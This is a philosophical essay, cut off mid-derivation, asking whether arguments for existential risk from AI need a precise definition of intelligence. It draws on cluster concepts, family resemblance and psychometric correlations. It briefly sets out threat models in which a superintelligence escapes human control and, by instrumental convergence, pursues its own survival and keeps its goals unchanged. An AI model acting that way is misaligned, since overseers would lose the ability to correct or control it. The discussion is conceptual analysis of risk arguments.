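# Intelligence as a cluster concept, and whether AI risk arguments need a precise definition of it

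## The objection that intelligence has no definition

In everyday use, intelligence is whatever enables some people, animals and machines to reason, learn, plan and solve problems better than others do. One argument about artificial intelligence (AI) is that people may build machines far more intelligent than any human, and that such machines could escape human control and do enormous harm, up to human extinction. Critics answer that nobody can say what intelligence is, so nobody can say what it would mean for a machine to have far more of it. Defenders reply that "intelligence", like "strength", names a group of abilities that tend to go together, and that this is an adequate definition.

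If the critics are right, the warning about AI has no meaning, so no discovery about machines could count for or against it. That would be worse than being false, because evidence can refute a false warning.

### The argument for risk

*Existential risk from AI and orthogonality* (Müller and Cannon, 2021) reduces the AI risk argument to two premises. The first is that superintelligent AI is a realistic prospect and would be out of human control. The second is that any level of intelligence can go with any goals. Together they seem to imply that superintelligent AI poses an existential risk, which here means a risk of human extinction. Both premises use the term "intelligence" or "superintelligence", and both need some explanation.

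The statistician I. J. Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that "can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Designing machines is one of those activities, so an ultraintelligent machine could design a better machine than people can, and that machine could design a better one still. Good called this process an intelligence explosion. He expected the first ultraintelligent machine to be the last invention people need ever make, provided that it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". The worry about AI risk is that this condition might not be met. The philosopher David Chalmers (2010) quotes the same passage in *The Singularity* but ends the quotation just before the condition.

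Chalmers also sets out Good's reasoning as an argument with two premises. The first is that there will be a system more intelligent than the most intelligent human. The second is that if there is such a system, there will be another at least as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse. The conclusion is that this far more intelligent system will exist. Chalmers says openly that the argument assumes there is such a thing as intelligence and that systems can be compared by how much of it they have.

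Writers now mostly call Good's machine a superintelligence. In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom tentatively defines one as any intellect that "greatly exceeds the cognitive performance of humans in virtually all ...". This definition concerns only performance, and leaves open how the machine works and whether it has conscious experiences. The computer scientist Yorick Wilks (2019) notes that Bostrom concedes a similar formula of his is vague. Wilks adds that the formula has to mention many domains because computers have long beaten people in narrow ones, from arithmetic to chess. To show why a superintelligence would be out of human control, Bostrom compares people with gorillas, whose fate now depends more on humans than on the gorillas themselves. The fate of humans would likewise depend on the superintelligence.

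That dependence would be harmless if great intelligence brought good intentions, but Bostrom (2012) argues in *The Superintelligent Will* that it need not. His orthogonality thesis holds that almost any level of intelligence can be combined with almost any final goal, meaning a goal that an agent pursues for its own sake. He uses "intelligence" here to mean skill at prediction, planning and finding means to ends, and this skill can serve any end, including counting the grains of sand on an island or making as many paperclips as possible. He allows a few exceptions. A very simple system might lack the memory to hold a complicated goal, and an intelligent system that urgently wanted to be unintelligent might not remain intelligent for long.

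Bostrom's argument relies on a narrow sense of "intelligent" that requires only skill at planning. He borrows the philosopher Derek Parfit's example of a man who cares about his future pains in the normal way, except that he is indifferent to any pain that will fall on a Tuesday. Parfit calls this indifference irrational. Bostrom takes no position on that, because the man may still plan flawlessly and so count as intelligent in Bostrom's sense. Even if there are moral truths that would move any fully rational being to act on them, a machine could be superb at planning and lack whatever faculty is needed to grasp them.

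The thesis concerns only which combinations are logically possible, as Bostrom says. *a tale of 2 5 orthogonality theses*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, criticizes people for defending this modest claim and then relying on a stronger one about which goals AI systems are likely to have. Bostrom partly fills the gap between the two claims with a further thesis, instrumental convergence. It holds that some intermediate aims, such as survival and keeping one's goals unchanged, help with almost any final goal, so a capable agent will probably pursue them whatever its final goal is.

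### Four complaints under one name

Someone who says "nobody knows what intelligence is" could be making any of at least four different objections to this argument, and answering one may not answer the others.

The simplest form of the objection is that nobody can define intelligence. Blili-Hamelin, Graziul and colleagues (2025) give a version of it in *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research*. They point out that psychologists, neuroscientists and cognitive scientists have studied human intelligence for generations and still do not agree on what it is, while AI developers define it in whatever way suits their benchmarks or sales. They are criticizing "artificial general intelligence" (AGI), a common name for human-level AI, as a research goal, but the worry also applies to risk, because nobody can refute a claim about something so loosely specified. Taken literally, the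 objection is false. Müller and Cannon mention that the AI researchers Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter distilled more than 70 definitions of intelligence into one, the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. Researchers do not agree on a definition, but disagreement alone does not make a concept useless. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues would accept this, since they treat privacy and fairness as contested ideas that remain worth using.

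A critic may instead hold that there is no single thing to define. This critic could accept exact definitions of memory, arithmetic and spatial reasoning, but deny that intelligence is a further thing behind them or made up of them. People often confuse this objection with the complaint about definitions. Economics from the Top Down's *Why 'General Intelligence' Doesn't Exist* (2020) denies in its title that general intelligence exists, yet one of its main complaints is that the idea is vague. It argues that everyday speech draws arbitrary lines, since we say that a person swims but a submarine propels itself, and that a person doing sums thinks but a computer computes. According to the essay, physicists gave "mass" their own meaning for this reason, while psychologists kept using the colloquial idea of intelligence. That may be a fair criticism of psychologists, but it does not show that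 general intelligence is unreal. Having an exact definition is a separate matter from existing, since "the largest prime number" is exactly defined but names nothing, and people used "heat" to name something real long before anyone could define it.

Another objection is to calling one system "more intelligent" than another. Even if intelligence exists, in the sense that there are several mental abilities and the word covers them all, it does not follow that any two systems can be ranked. *contra alexander on the bitter lesson and iq* has a good test question: which is smarter, a large language model (the kind of system behind chatbots) or a self-driving car? Somebody could know everything about both and still have no answer. Suppose the language model scores 9 for writing and 2 for driving, and the car scores 3 and 7. The model comes out ahead only if writing carries more than five elevenths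 of the total weight, and nothing about either machine fixes the weights. Chalmers separates this doubt from the doubt about whether intelligence exists, and at first sets both aside by assuming a measure that gives every system a number.

The strength of the objection to "more" depends on how the argument is worded. Good's definition avoids the objection, because a machine that beats everybody at every intellectual activity ranks first however those activities are weighted. Bostrom's avoids it only in part, since somebody has to decide which domains are "of interest" and how many exceptions "virtually all" permits. Chalmers's mouse comparison is the most vulnerable of the three. The claim that a machine is as far beyond Einstein as Einstein is beyond a mouse compares two distances, and a ranking doesn't supply distances, just as a list of runners in finishing order doesn't show how much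 each won or lost by.

The remaining objection is that the risk argument equivocates, using "intelligence" in two different senses. A simple example of equivocation is this argument: feathers are light, and what is light cannot be dark, so feathers cannot be dark. Each premise is true in some sense of "light", but the conclusion is false. Müller and Cannon say the risk argument has the same fault. In the premise about losing control, they say, "intelligence" means something like human intelligence, only more of it, and humans can reflect on their goals and change them. In the orthogonality thesis, it means skill in pursuing goals that somebody else has fixed. They accept each premise in its own sense but deny that the two combine into a valid argument. They also say that their objection is more than a complaint about undefined terms. Defining "intelligence" would not automatically answer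 it, and might strengthen it, because clearer definitions of the two senses would make the difference between them easier to see.

### Classical definitions and why they are rare

A person who demands a definition of intelligence before discussing it often wants what philosophers call a classical definition, which is a list of conditions that are each necessary and together sufficient for a word to apply. For example, a bachelor has to be unmarried and a man, and anybody who is both is a bachelor. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Classical Theory of Concepts*, the conditions must hold across all possible cases, so a list that fits every actual bachelor still fails if it could be wrong about an imaginary one.

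Such definitions are appealing because one list of conditions would serve several purposes, as Margolis and Laurence (2023) explain in *Concepts*. People would acquire a concept by putting the conditions together, classify a new object by checking it against each condition, and use the word to refer to whatever met them all. Socrates asks for definitions of this type in Plato's dialogues, and for most of the history of Western philosophy few people doubted that the important words had them.

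In *Classical Theory of Concepts*, the philosopher Panu Raatikainen calls it an undeniable fact that few satisfactory definitions exist, and his examples show several ways a definition can fail. One candidate defines a tiger as a large, carnivorous, four-legged cat with a tawny coat, blackish stripes and a white belly. These conditions are not necessary, because a tame vegetarian tiger with three legs and no stripes is still a tiger. They are not sufficient either, because an animal might meet them all but have a quite different inner nature, in which case it would not be a tiger. Definitions of "lemon" fail in the same ways. Words such as "bald" and "short" are hard to define for a different reason, which is that no sharp boundary separates what they apply to from what they don't.

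Even an exact scientific definition may not last. In Newton's physics, momentum was defined as mass times velocity. Physicists also found that momentum is conserved (the total stays the same when bodies collide), which they at first treated as an ordinary discovery. When Einstein's special theory of relativity clashed with the formula, physicists dropped the formula. A statement that had seemed true by definition was as open to revision as any other. Raatikainen takes this lesson from W. V. Quine and Hilary Putnam, who concluded that "bachelor" and "vixen" are special cases and poor models for concepts in general.

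"Intelligence" lacks a classical definition, but so does "tiger", and nobody concludes from this that tigers are harmless. The complaint that nobody can define intelligence is therefore, by itself, a weak reason to dismiss the risk argument outright.

The same examples also partly support the critic. Tigers share a genetic structure and a line of descent, which settle doubtful cases even if the speaker has never heard of genes, and it is far from obvious that anything does this for intelligence. The momentum example doesn't help the defender much either, because physicists had an exact formula for momentum before relativity and a different one after it, and could measure it at both times. A critic who stops demanding a definition that holds in every possible case can still ask for one that is good enough to measure intelligence with.

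### The reply in five claims

Defenders of the risk argument generally decline to supply a classical definition. The blogger Scott Alexander makes the case for doing without one in Astral Codex Ten's *We're Not Platonists, We've Just Learned The Bitter Lesson* (2023), and Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares hold, in If Anyone Builds It's *Is intelligence a meaningful concept?*, that people need no precise definition either to build intelligence or to come to harm from it. Their reply is easier to test in pieces:

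1. People can use a word to say true things without a classical definition, if the abilities it covers go together.
2. The abilities that people call intelligence go together in humans and animals.
3. They go together in AI systems.
4. So the statement that a machine is far more intelligent than any human can be true or false.
5. The risk argument needs no more than that.

Abilities go together to the extent that whoever has more of one tends to have more of the others, so that a test of one is evidence about the rest. If you could tell nothing from a child's arithmetic about how well the child reads or solves puzzles, it would be misleading to write "bright" on a school report.

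The first claim in the list, about words, is conditional, and most of the dispute over whether its condition holds has to be settled by observation. Psychologists can test people and zoologists can test animals, but their results don't settle the matter for machines. An engineer can build a system for only one task, and chess programs have shown for decades how capable such a system can be. The reply therefore needs a separate claim about AI systems, and tests of people and animals can't supply the evidence for it.

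The fourth claim is modest. Alexander concludes only that an intelligence explosion is a coherent idea. Showing that a statement can be true or false doesn't show that it is true, and he leaves the likelihood of an explosion to other arguments.

A critic could accept everything up to that point and still reject the last claim. "Far more intelligent than any human" might be meaningful, and even true of some machine, while the two premises still use "intelligent" in the two senses that Müller and Cannon describe. Or the phrase might be meaningful but too coarse to determine whether a machine could escape human control. A machine could outdo people at most intellectual tasks but lack the particular skills needed to escape, or it could have those skills and few others.

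## Family resemblance and cluster concepts

The defenders' first claim was that people can use a word to say true things without a classical definition, provided that the abilities it covers go together. Philosophers have argued well that a word doesn't need such a definition. Whether the abilities go together is a separate question, because a word can work perfectly well without a definition even if they don't.

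### Wittgenstein on games

People who argue that we can do without definitions usually cite the philosopher Ludwig Wittgenstein. In *Philosophical Investigations* (1953), he asks what board games, card games, ball games and athletic games have in common. He tells readers to look for a common feature rather than assume there must be one because we call them all games. Many games have a winner and a loser, but there are no competing players in patience or in a child's game of throwing a ball at a wall and catching it. Chess and tennis take different kinds of skill. Singing and dancing games are entertaining but lack most of the other features. From one group of games to the next, some similarities disappear and others appear.

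Wittgenstein calls these overlapping similarities family resemblances. Members of a family may share a build, an eye color or a way of walking, even if no trait is common to all of them. He also compares the concept of number to a thread, which is strong because many fibers overlap, although no fiber runs its whole length.

Wittgenstein then considers the objection that someone who can't say where games end doesn't know what "game" means. He replies that nobody has drawn the boundary, so the speaker isn't failing to know where it is. A person in a city square can point and say "Stay roughly here" and be understood without marking out a region. Similarly, people could measure lengths in paces before anyone fixed a pace at 75 centimeters. If someone objects that the pace wasn't an exact measure until then, he answers that it was an inexact one.

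This is a good answer to anyone who thinks that a word without a definition has no meaning. But Wittgenstein concedes that we can draw a boundary around a concept for a special purpose, and that the concept may need one for that purpose. Measuring in paces is precise enough for telling a child where to stand, but not for ordering curtains. A critic of the AI risk argument can say that forecasting a catastrophe is more like ordering curtains, and so needs a more precise definition of intelligence.

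Scholars still disagree about exactly what Wittgenstein was claiming, according to *Philosophical Investigations 65ff*, an online commentary on these remarks. But he was plainly asking whether all the things a word applies to must share a feature, not whether the features of games predict one another. He showed that no common feature is needed.

### From resemblance to cluster concepts

Family resemblance leaves open how much similarity is enough, and later philosophers tried to be stricter. In 1962 Hilary Putnam distinguished words like "bachelor", which have a single criterion, from words like "crow", whose meaning comes from a cluster of properties, any of which speakers might have to give up. He called some scientific terms, such as "energy", law-cluster terms because he thought their clusters consisted of laws and general principles. "Momentum" fits this description, since physicists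 kept the term when they dropped its old formula because of relativity.

The fullest account of a cluster concept comes from the philosophy of art, where Berys Gaut published "'Art' as a Cluster Concept" in 2000. Helliwell, in *AI and the Cluster Account of Art*, traces the approach to Wittgenstein's discussion of proper names, which John Searle developed in 1958. Gaut proposes a list of properties that count toward something's being art. Longworth and Scarantino (2010), in *The Disjunctive Theory of Art*, restate his account as four conditions:

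- Anything that has all the properties on the list is art.
- Some selections of fewer properties are also enough, though it may be unclear whether a particular selection is.
- No property on the list is necessary.
- Anything that has none of the properties is not art.

Gaut's list has ten conditions, among them beauty, expressing emotion, intellectual challenge, a high degree of skill, and the intention to make a work of art. He defends them case by case. He says ancient Egyptian art is not intellectually challenging, does not show an individual point of view, and did not come from an intention to make art. We still call it art, and can point to its beauty, skill and complex meanings. Picasso's *Les Demoiselles d'Avignon* is not beautiful in Gaut's narrow sense, but it qualifies as art by meeting other conditions.

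Fokt (2014) explains in *The Cluster Account of Art* that Gaut thinks we can neither set a minimum number of properties for a cluster concept nor give each property a reliable weight. Philosophy papers, for example, can be original, intricate and intellectually challenging without being art. We have to judge whether each combination of properties is enough. Fokt points out that ten properties yield 1,024 combinations, and that every further property doubles the number. He also notes that two works can both be art without sharing any property on the list.

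That last possibility would limit what you can learn from the word. If you hear only that an object is art, you know that it has some acceptable combination of properties. If you then find out that it is skillfully made and belongs to an established art form, you still can't tell from Gaut's conditions whether it is also likely to be beautiful.

### Features that predict one another

Defenders of the risk argument have more than family resemblance in mind. In *The Cluster Structure of Thingspace*, Yudkowsky (2008) pictures each object as a point in a space with one dimension for every property. If you plot robins by mass and volume, the points fall roughly along a line, because heavier robins are also bigger. If you plot all birds by all their properties, robins, sparrows and pigeons crowd together in the middle, eagles and falcons lie a little way off, and penguins and ostriches lie further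 out, though still much closer to other birds than a human would be.

On this view, the cluster exists before anyone names it. People notice that certain things are alike in many ways and attach a word to them. "Feathered flying things" is a good definition of birds, even though penguins don't fly, because it directs the listener to the right cluster. Yudkowsky says we may fairly call objections to such a definition nitpicking.

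Accusing someone of nitpicking over a definition is fair only once somebody has found that the traits in question go together. The accusation is fair for birds, because everyone can see that feathers, beaks and eggs go together. Critics dispute whether the abilities we call intelligence go together in the same way, particularly in machines.

A correlational cluster is a set of features that occur together more often than chance would predict. Having some of the features is evidence of having the rest, and a small calculation shows how strong that evidence can be. Suppose that 1,000 of 2,000 objects belong to some group, and that each of three features is present in 90 percent of members and 10 percent of non-members. The features are independent among members and among non-members, so a member with one feature is no more likely than other members to have another.

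Suppose you pick an object at random. The chance that it has the third feature is 50 percent, since 900 members and 100 non-members have it. If you then find that the object has the first feature, the chance rises to 82 percent, because 820 of the 1,000 objects with that feature (810 members and 10 non-members) also have the third. If you find that it has the second feature too, the chance rises to about 89 percent, because 730 of the 820 objects with the first two features (729 members and one non-member) also have the third.

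The two features made it very likely that the object was a member of the group, and members usually have the third feature. You didn't need a definition of the group or to be told which group the object belonged to. The chance that the object has the third feature can't rise above 90 percent, however many other such features you find, because a tenth of members lack it.

A contrasting example is a word made up by rule. A post office calls a parcel "special" if at least two of these are true: it is heavier than the average parcel, it was posted on an even-numbered date, and it is going to an even-numbered house. "Special" meets all four of Gaut's conditions. No feature is necessary, any two are enough, and the special parcels resemble one another in overlapping ways. If each feature is true of half of all parcels, independently of the others, then half of all parcels are special, just as half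 of the objects in the other example were members. But if you know that a parcel is heavy and was posted on the 14th, the chance that it is going to an even-numbered house is still 50 percent.

How common each feature is doesn't reveal this difference, because a rule can produce the same rates as a real cluster. Three quarters of special parcels are heavy, compared with one quarter of the others, only because the rule picks out parcels for having these features. In a correlational cluster like the first one with the same rates, having two features would raise the chance of the third to 70 percent.

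The AI risk argument depends on inferences of this type. People see that a machine can write, calculate and program, and infer that it can probably also plan, or soon will be able to. This inference may be strong if the abilities form a correlational cluster, but it is worthless if "intelligent" is like "special", however comfortably we use the word. So Wittgenstein's point about games is not enough to support the argument, which also depends on how abilities are distributed.

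That fact has to hold for the things to which the inference applies. Suppose engineers build another 820 objects with the first two features but not the third, and add them to the 2,000. Now 1,640 objects have the first two features, and only 730 of those, about 45 percent, have the third. The old figure of 89 percent is still correct for the original objects but not for the enlarged collection. Findings about people and animals could fail for machines in the same way.

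Intelligence also differs from being a bird in that it comes in degrees. The robins' mass and volume are a better model for such words, because everything being compared has both properties, and things with more of one tend to have more of the other. The same may be true of the abilities that make up strength. The calculation above doesn't explain why features occur together. Richard Boyd's account of natural kinds as homeostatic property clusters adds that something in the world keeps them together, which would be a reason to expect the pattern to continue.

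### What typicality experiments found

Rosch and Mervis (1975), in *Family Resemblances*, used a survey to study what Wittgenstein had only told his readers to look at. Psychologists already knew that people find some members of a category more typical than others. A chair, for example, is a more typical piece of furniture than a radio. To explain this, Rosch and Mervis predicted that the most typical members would share the most features with other members.

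In their first experiment they used six categories (furniture, vehicles, fruit, weapons, vegetables and clothing) with 20 items in each. They asked 400 students to list the attributes of six items each, with a minute and a half per item, so that 20 students described every item. Two judges removed obvious mistakes and, when an attribute listed for one item clearly applied to others, added it to those items too. An attribute's score was the number of items in the category that had it, and an item's score was the total of its attributes' scores. For example, an attribute shared by 15 of the 20 vehicles would add 15 points to the score of each of those vehicles.

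The students' lists largely fit Wittgenstein's account. In four of the categories only one attribute applied to all 20 items, and in the other two none did. Even an attribute shared by every item did not always distinguish the category, since "you eat it" is true of every fruit but also of bread. The results also strongly supported the prediction about typicality. Rosch and Mervis ranked the items by score and compared the order with earlier ratings of how typical each item was. The correlations ranged from 0.84 for vegetables to 0.94 for weapons, where 1 would mean that the two orders were identical.

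They also found a likely reason why people are so sure that the members of a category have something in common. The five most typical vehicles shared 36 attributes, while the five least typical shared two. For fruit, the figures were 16 and none. Somebody who hears "fruit" and thinks of oranges and apples will find many common features, and may not notice that none are left once less typical fruits such as olives are included.

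*Nature of Categories*, a textbook chapter, argues that typical items are not merely the ones we meet most often, since we see rugs as often as tables but find tables much more typical as furniture. Rosch and Mervis also tested made-up categories of letter strings, which nobody could have met before. Strings that shared more letters with the rest of their category were easier to learn, and people recognized them faster and rated them as more typical.

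These results are good evidence that ordinary categories have a family-resemblance structure. They are weaker evidence of correlation, because the score measures how widely members share each feature, not whether one feature predicts another. Special parcels would pass the test even though their three features are unrelated, because a parcel that meets all three conditions shares more with the other special parcels than one that meets only two, and so would get the highest score.

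Rosch and Mervis believe that the world contains correlated features. They write that "information-rich bundles of attributes" set chairs and cars apart from other things, and they suggest that people form categories to match these bundles. Tversky and Hemenway, in *Objects, Parts, and Categories*, also credit them with observing that attributes are unevenly distributed over the objects in the world. Such correlations are very plausible for chairs and cars. To show them for any other word, one has to measure how the features occur together, because asking people which examples seem typical doesn't establish this.

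Typicality is also a poor sign that a word lacks a definition. In 1983 the psychologists Armstrong, Gleitman and Gleitman found that people rate some odd numbers as better examples of odd numbers than others, even though "odd number" has a sharp definition that every odd number meets completely. This does not refute Rosch and Mervis, who had already written that their principle applies to categories whether or not they have formal criteria. A defender of the risk argument therefore can't show that intelligence has no definition by pointing out that Einstein seems a more typical case of it than a chess program.

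### A definition in disguise?

Several philosophers of art have replied that Gaut gave a definition after all. Stephen Davies pointed out that a list of sufficient combinations, joined by "or", is an adequate set of conditions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Definition of Art* (2007) describes the result as a long and complicated but finite disjunction, and reports the objection that it is hard to see why this isn't a definition.

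Longworth and Scarantino accept the point and build on it. In their version, a concept has a disjunctive definition if it applies to just those things that have, for instance, P, Q and R; or Q, R, S and T; or Q and W. Each combination has to be minimal, meaning that if you take away any one property, the rest are no longer enough.

The minimality requirement repairs a fault that Aaron Meskin found in Gaut's account. If we add "made on a Thursday" to Gaut's ten properties, all eleven together are still sufficient for being art, and the new one is not necessary, so the longer list meets all of Gaut's conditions. Being made on a Thursday would then count toward being art, which is absurd. Longworth and Scarantino exclude this property because it is never needed to make a combination of properties sufficient for being art.

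In *The Cluster Account of Art Defended* (2005), Gaut maintained against Davies and others that art is a cluster concept and so can't be defined. Fokt considers the disagreement largely terminological, since Gaut is answering the question "what is art?" whatever we call his answer. Wittgenstein had already considered the suggestion that what games have in common is the disjunction of all their common properties. He called this playing with a word, as if the overlapping of a thread's fibers were itself a fiber running through the whole thread. He added that the use of "game" has no closed boundary, so a finished list of properties would describe some tidier concept. That is a fair reply about games, but it raises the question of what entitles anyone to add a new property to the list.

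Davies and his allies seem to be right that a cluster concept with a complete list has a definition, though not a classical one. This does not harm the risk argument, because its defenders wanted to show that "intelligence" is meaningful without a classical definition, and a disjunctive one would serve that purpose. However, a disjunctive definition would not give them the inference they need. "Special" has an exact disjunctive definition but supports no prediction about parcels, and people could predict a great deal about birds long before they could define them. Davies's point does entitle critics to ask which combinations of abilities are supposed to be enough.

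Another objection is that clusters aren't meant to say what a thing is. The blog post *Cluster Concepts* (2010) argues that they supply "diagnostic definitions", which help us recognize an instance. A doctor recognizes measles by the rash and fever, but measles is a viral infection, and a patient could have it without the rash. The abilities we call intelligence may similarly be signs of something else. That would matter a good deal to a psychologist but less to the risk argument, because the abilities themselves would do the damage, whatever underlies them.

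### Resemblance is cheap

Some philosophers hold that a thing is art if it resembles certain standard examples of art. But everything resembles everything else in some way. Longworth and Scarantino repeat Noël Carroll's example of an alien carburetor, which resembles Rodin's *The Gates of Hell* at least in being a material object. The carburetor would therefore be a sculpture unless only certain resemblances count, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy says that naming those resemblances amounts to giving a definition.

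A cluster account escapes the first difficulty by listing the properties that count. A correlational cluster has a further defense, because a property that everything has can't be evidence for anything. Fokt's joking example of a property we might have to inspect is being more than 231 meters away from Jupiter. This is true of every work of art and everything else on Earth, so it doesn't make any other property more likely. Being made on a Thursday is also uninformative, because it is presumably as common among other objects as among works of art. We can discard such properties by counting how often they occur, without consulting our intuitions about what art is.

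Someone still has to choose which features to count. Yudkowsky mentions that his imaginary space would have separate dimensions for mass, volume and density, although any two of these determine the third. Anyone could produce an impressive cluster by listing the same feature several times under different names. A correlation among abilities is informative only if the abilities are different to begin with. Scores on ten tests of mental arithmetic will correlate very closely, but that is almost no evidence about whether skill at arithmetic correlates with skill at planning.

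### Vague, contested and ambiguous words

A word can be vague without expressing a cluster concept, and vice versa, although people often call cluster concepts vague. "Short" is vague but concerns only one feature, height. The post office's "special" is a cluster concept but is not vague once the parcels have been weighed. Longworth and Scarantino point out more generally that a disjunction is precise if each combination in it is precise. "Game" is both vague and a cluster concept, and "intelligent" probably is too.

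Other words cause trouble because people disagree about which features ought to count. The philosopher W. B. Gallie called such concepts essentially contested, and Magnus (2022), in *clusters without cluster concepts*, thinks that art is one of them. Magnus argues that the features of art have no fixed weights that a trained network could learn and use to give, say, the *Mona Lisa* a score of .99 and Marcel Duchamp's *Fountain* only .73. Someone who says that *Fountain* is art because it is original is arguing that originality should matter, not reporting how much it already does. Fokt gives an example in which the weights appear to shift. Kazimir Malevich's *Black Square* of 1915 is art partly because it was so original, but if someone had painted an identical square in the 17th century, we would probably not call it art.

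"Intelligence" is contested in this way too, as anyone who tries to rank a language model against a self-driving car will find. The disagreement matters most when the abilities being compared are weakly correlated, because the ranking then depends on how much weight each ability gets. If the system that is better at one ability is nearly always better at the others, people who weight the abilities differently will still produce much the same ranking and don't need to settle their disagreement.

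Ambiguity is different again, because an ambiguous word has more than one meaning. The financial and river meanings of "bank" are unrelated, but the senses of an ambiguous word can also be closely related, which makes the ambiguity harder to notice. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy mentions the healthiness of Socrates and the healthiness of his diet. The diet is healthy because it helps to keep Socrates healthy, but it would be a mistake to conclude that the diet has a sound heart because healthy things have sound hearts. So even if intelligence is a cluster concept, Müller and Cannon may still be right that the risk argument equivocates, because reflecting on one's goals and pursuing them skillfully could both belong to the cluster and yet be different things.

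## Intelligence compared with strength: correlated abilities in humans and animals

Only measurement can show whether the abilities people call intelligence correlate with one another. In an essay for Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander argues that they do, and compares intelligence with strength. He describes concepts in general as "bundles of useful correlations" and thinks strength and intelligence are ordinary examples.

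### Tyson, a grandmother and Schwarzenegger

When Alexander says that the boxer Mike Tyson is stronger than his grandmother, he means that Tyson could lift heavier weights, beat her at boxing and wrestling, grip harder, and so on, not that Tyson has more of some essence of strength. Each claim about what Tyson could do can be divided endlessly into narrower ones, such as a claim about grip measured in a certain way on a certain day. People just say "stronger" because the claims correlate so closely that they are probably all true or all false.

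Comparing Tyson with Arnold Schwarzenegger is harder. Tyson might win a boxing match while Schwarzenegger lifts more. Neither man would then be objectively stronger, and insisting on an answer would stretch the concept too far. Alexander treats intelligence the same way. Einstein is more intelligent than a toddler because he is better at arithmetic, riddles, reading and learning how to build things. But Einstein was better at physics and Beethoven at composing, so we may be unable to say which was smarter.

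Alexander concedes that if arm strength turned out not to correlate with grip strength, and neither correlated with winning fights, people could fairly call "strength" a worthless concept and abandon it. The same would be true of intelligence if mental abilities didn't correlate with each other or with success at the tasks they are supposed to help with.

*There is no such thing as strength*, a parody, makes the comparison too. Its narrator complains that few people can define strength, and that "the ability to lift heavy objects" leaves out throwing, running long distances and balancing on a tightrope. This works well as satire of people who demand definitions, but the list also raises a real problem. Champion weightlifters are rarely champion distance runners, so it isn't obvious that all these abilities belong to one cluster.

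Alexander uses strength again to explain an intelligence explosion. Suppose a box with a very tight lid contains steroids. Anyone strong enough to open it can take the steroids and become even stronger, which is a harmless and rather dull "strength explosion". He thinks people have already had mild intelligence explosions. They became smart enough to invent writing, which let them teach one another more, and later to discover iodine supplements, which raised average IQ by a few points.

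The box gives only one boost, but Good's explosion needs a long series of them. If there were a second box, with more steroids and a tighter lid, the first dose would help you open it only if it had strengthened your hands. If it had strengthened only your legs, the process would stop there. In the same way, an intelligence explosion continues only if each new machine is better at designing machines, whatever else it is better at. How far an explosion would go therefore depends partly on which abilities improve together.

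### Checking the two correlations

For evidence about people, Alexander relies mainly on two correlations. He gives the correlation between verbal and math scores on the SAT, an American college entrance test, as 0.72, and the correlation between the grip strength of a person's two hands as 0.76. Because the figures are so close, he concludes that intelligence is a useful concept in the same way that strength is.

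The SAT figure is real, but it is an estimate. Mattern and Patterson (2011), in *Validity of the SAT for Predicting Third-Year Grades*, report a correlation of 0.72 between critical reading and math for 63,736 students at 60 colleges. The correlation in the students' actual scores was 0.48. Colleges tend to admit people with high scores, so the sample contains few low scorers, and a correlation shrinks when the people in a sample are alike. Mattern and Patterson corrected for this. Westrick, Marini and colleagues (2019), in *Validity of the SAT® for Predicting First-Year Grades and Retention*, did the same for a redesigned version of the test, and the correlation among their 223,858 students rose from 0.58 to 0.78. Alexander is talking about people in general, so the corrected figures suit his claim better, although not everybody takes the SAT.

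Suppose verbal and math scores follow bell curves and have a correlation of 0.72. If you pick two test-takers at random, the one who did better on the verbal part will also have done better at math about 76 percent of the time. That rises to about 99 percent when their verbal scores differ by three standard deviations, which is roughly the gap between an average student and the best of 700. When the scores differ by only half a standard deviation, it falls to about 64 percent.

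Tyson's strength is easy to compare with a grandmother's and hard to compare with Schwarzenegger's because a big lead in one ability is a much better sign of a lead in the others than a small lead is. The abilities correlate just as closely in both cases.

The figure for grip strength is more doubtful. Alexander gives no source for it, and other measurements are higher. *Handgrip Maximal Voluntary Isometric Contraction Does Not Correlate with Thenar Motor Unit* gives a correlation of 0.945 between the right and left hands of 69 people. *A Pilot Study of Five Types of Maximum Hand Strength* gives correlations mostly between 0.87 and 0.96 for factory workers in Taiwan. Next to these figures, the correlation between verbal and mathematical ability is much weaker than Alexander's comparison suggests.

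But squeezing with the left hand is almost the same ability as squeezing with the right, whereas reading is quite different from math, so a person's two hands are a poor comparison for the SAT. Grip and thumb strength are a fairer one. The Taiwanese researchers measured both in the workers and found a correlation of only 0.45 to 0.65. The SAT correlation compares well with that. So Alexander probably had the wrong number for grip, but the fairer comparison supports his conclusion.

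Alexander also mentions Garry Kasparov, the former world chess champion, who scored 135 on an IQ test. He thinks it is right to be surprised both that the best chess player in the world probably had a lower IQ than some professors at the local university, and that a man selected only for chess scored in the top 1 percent. A rough calculation supports him. An IQ of 135 is about 2.3 standard deviations above average, while the best of a hundred million people at any skill would be about 5.6 above. Kasparov's score is therefore about what you would expect if chess skill had a correlation of 0.4 with IQ, though this is only one man's score on one test.

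### Spearman and the general factor

Alexander calls these correlations "the famous g". The idea comes from the psychologist Charles Spearman, who noticed in 1904 that students who did well in one school subject tended to do well in the others. Psychologists have since found that scores on many types of mental tests all correlate positively with one another, which they call the "positive manifold".

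Spearman explained the pattern by treating each grade as the sum of a general factor that affects every subject, a specific factor that affects only that subject, and some luck. The specific factors are uncorrelated with one another, so English and math grades are correlated only because the general factor contributes to both. Psychologists came to call this general factor g.

The theory predicts that, among students with equal g, those who are better at English are no more likely than the rest to be better at math. According to the statistician Cosma Shalizi in *g, a Statistical Myth* (2007), Spearman's own data fit this prediction well, but larger and more varied data did not. Psychologists responded by adding factors for groups of similar tests. They kept the name g for the largest factor, which accounts for most of the correlation. In this modern sense, g is a weighted total of a person's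 scores, with the weights chosen to preserve as much as possible of the differences between people.

How good a summary this is depends on how many tests there are and how closely they correlate. In the simplest case there are k tests, and every pair of them has the same correlation r. The best single summary, which statisticians call the first principal component, then accounts for this share of the variance (a measure of how much scores differ):

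(1 + (k − 1)r) / k

To see why, suppose each of the k tests is scaled to have a variance of 1, so that the total variance is k. Every pair of tests has the same correlation, r, so the best single summary weights the tests equally. The sum of the scores has a variance of k + k(k − 1)r, because each test contributes 1 and each of the k(k − 1) ordered pairs of different tests contributes r. Dividing by k corrects for the sum's larger scale, so the summary accounts for 1 + (k − 1)r of the total variance of k.

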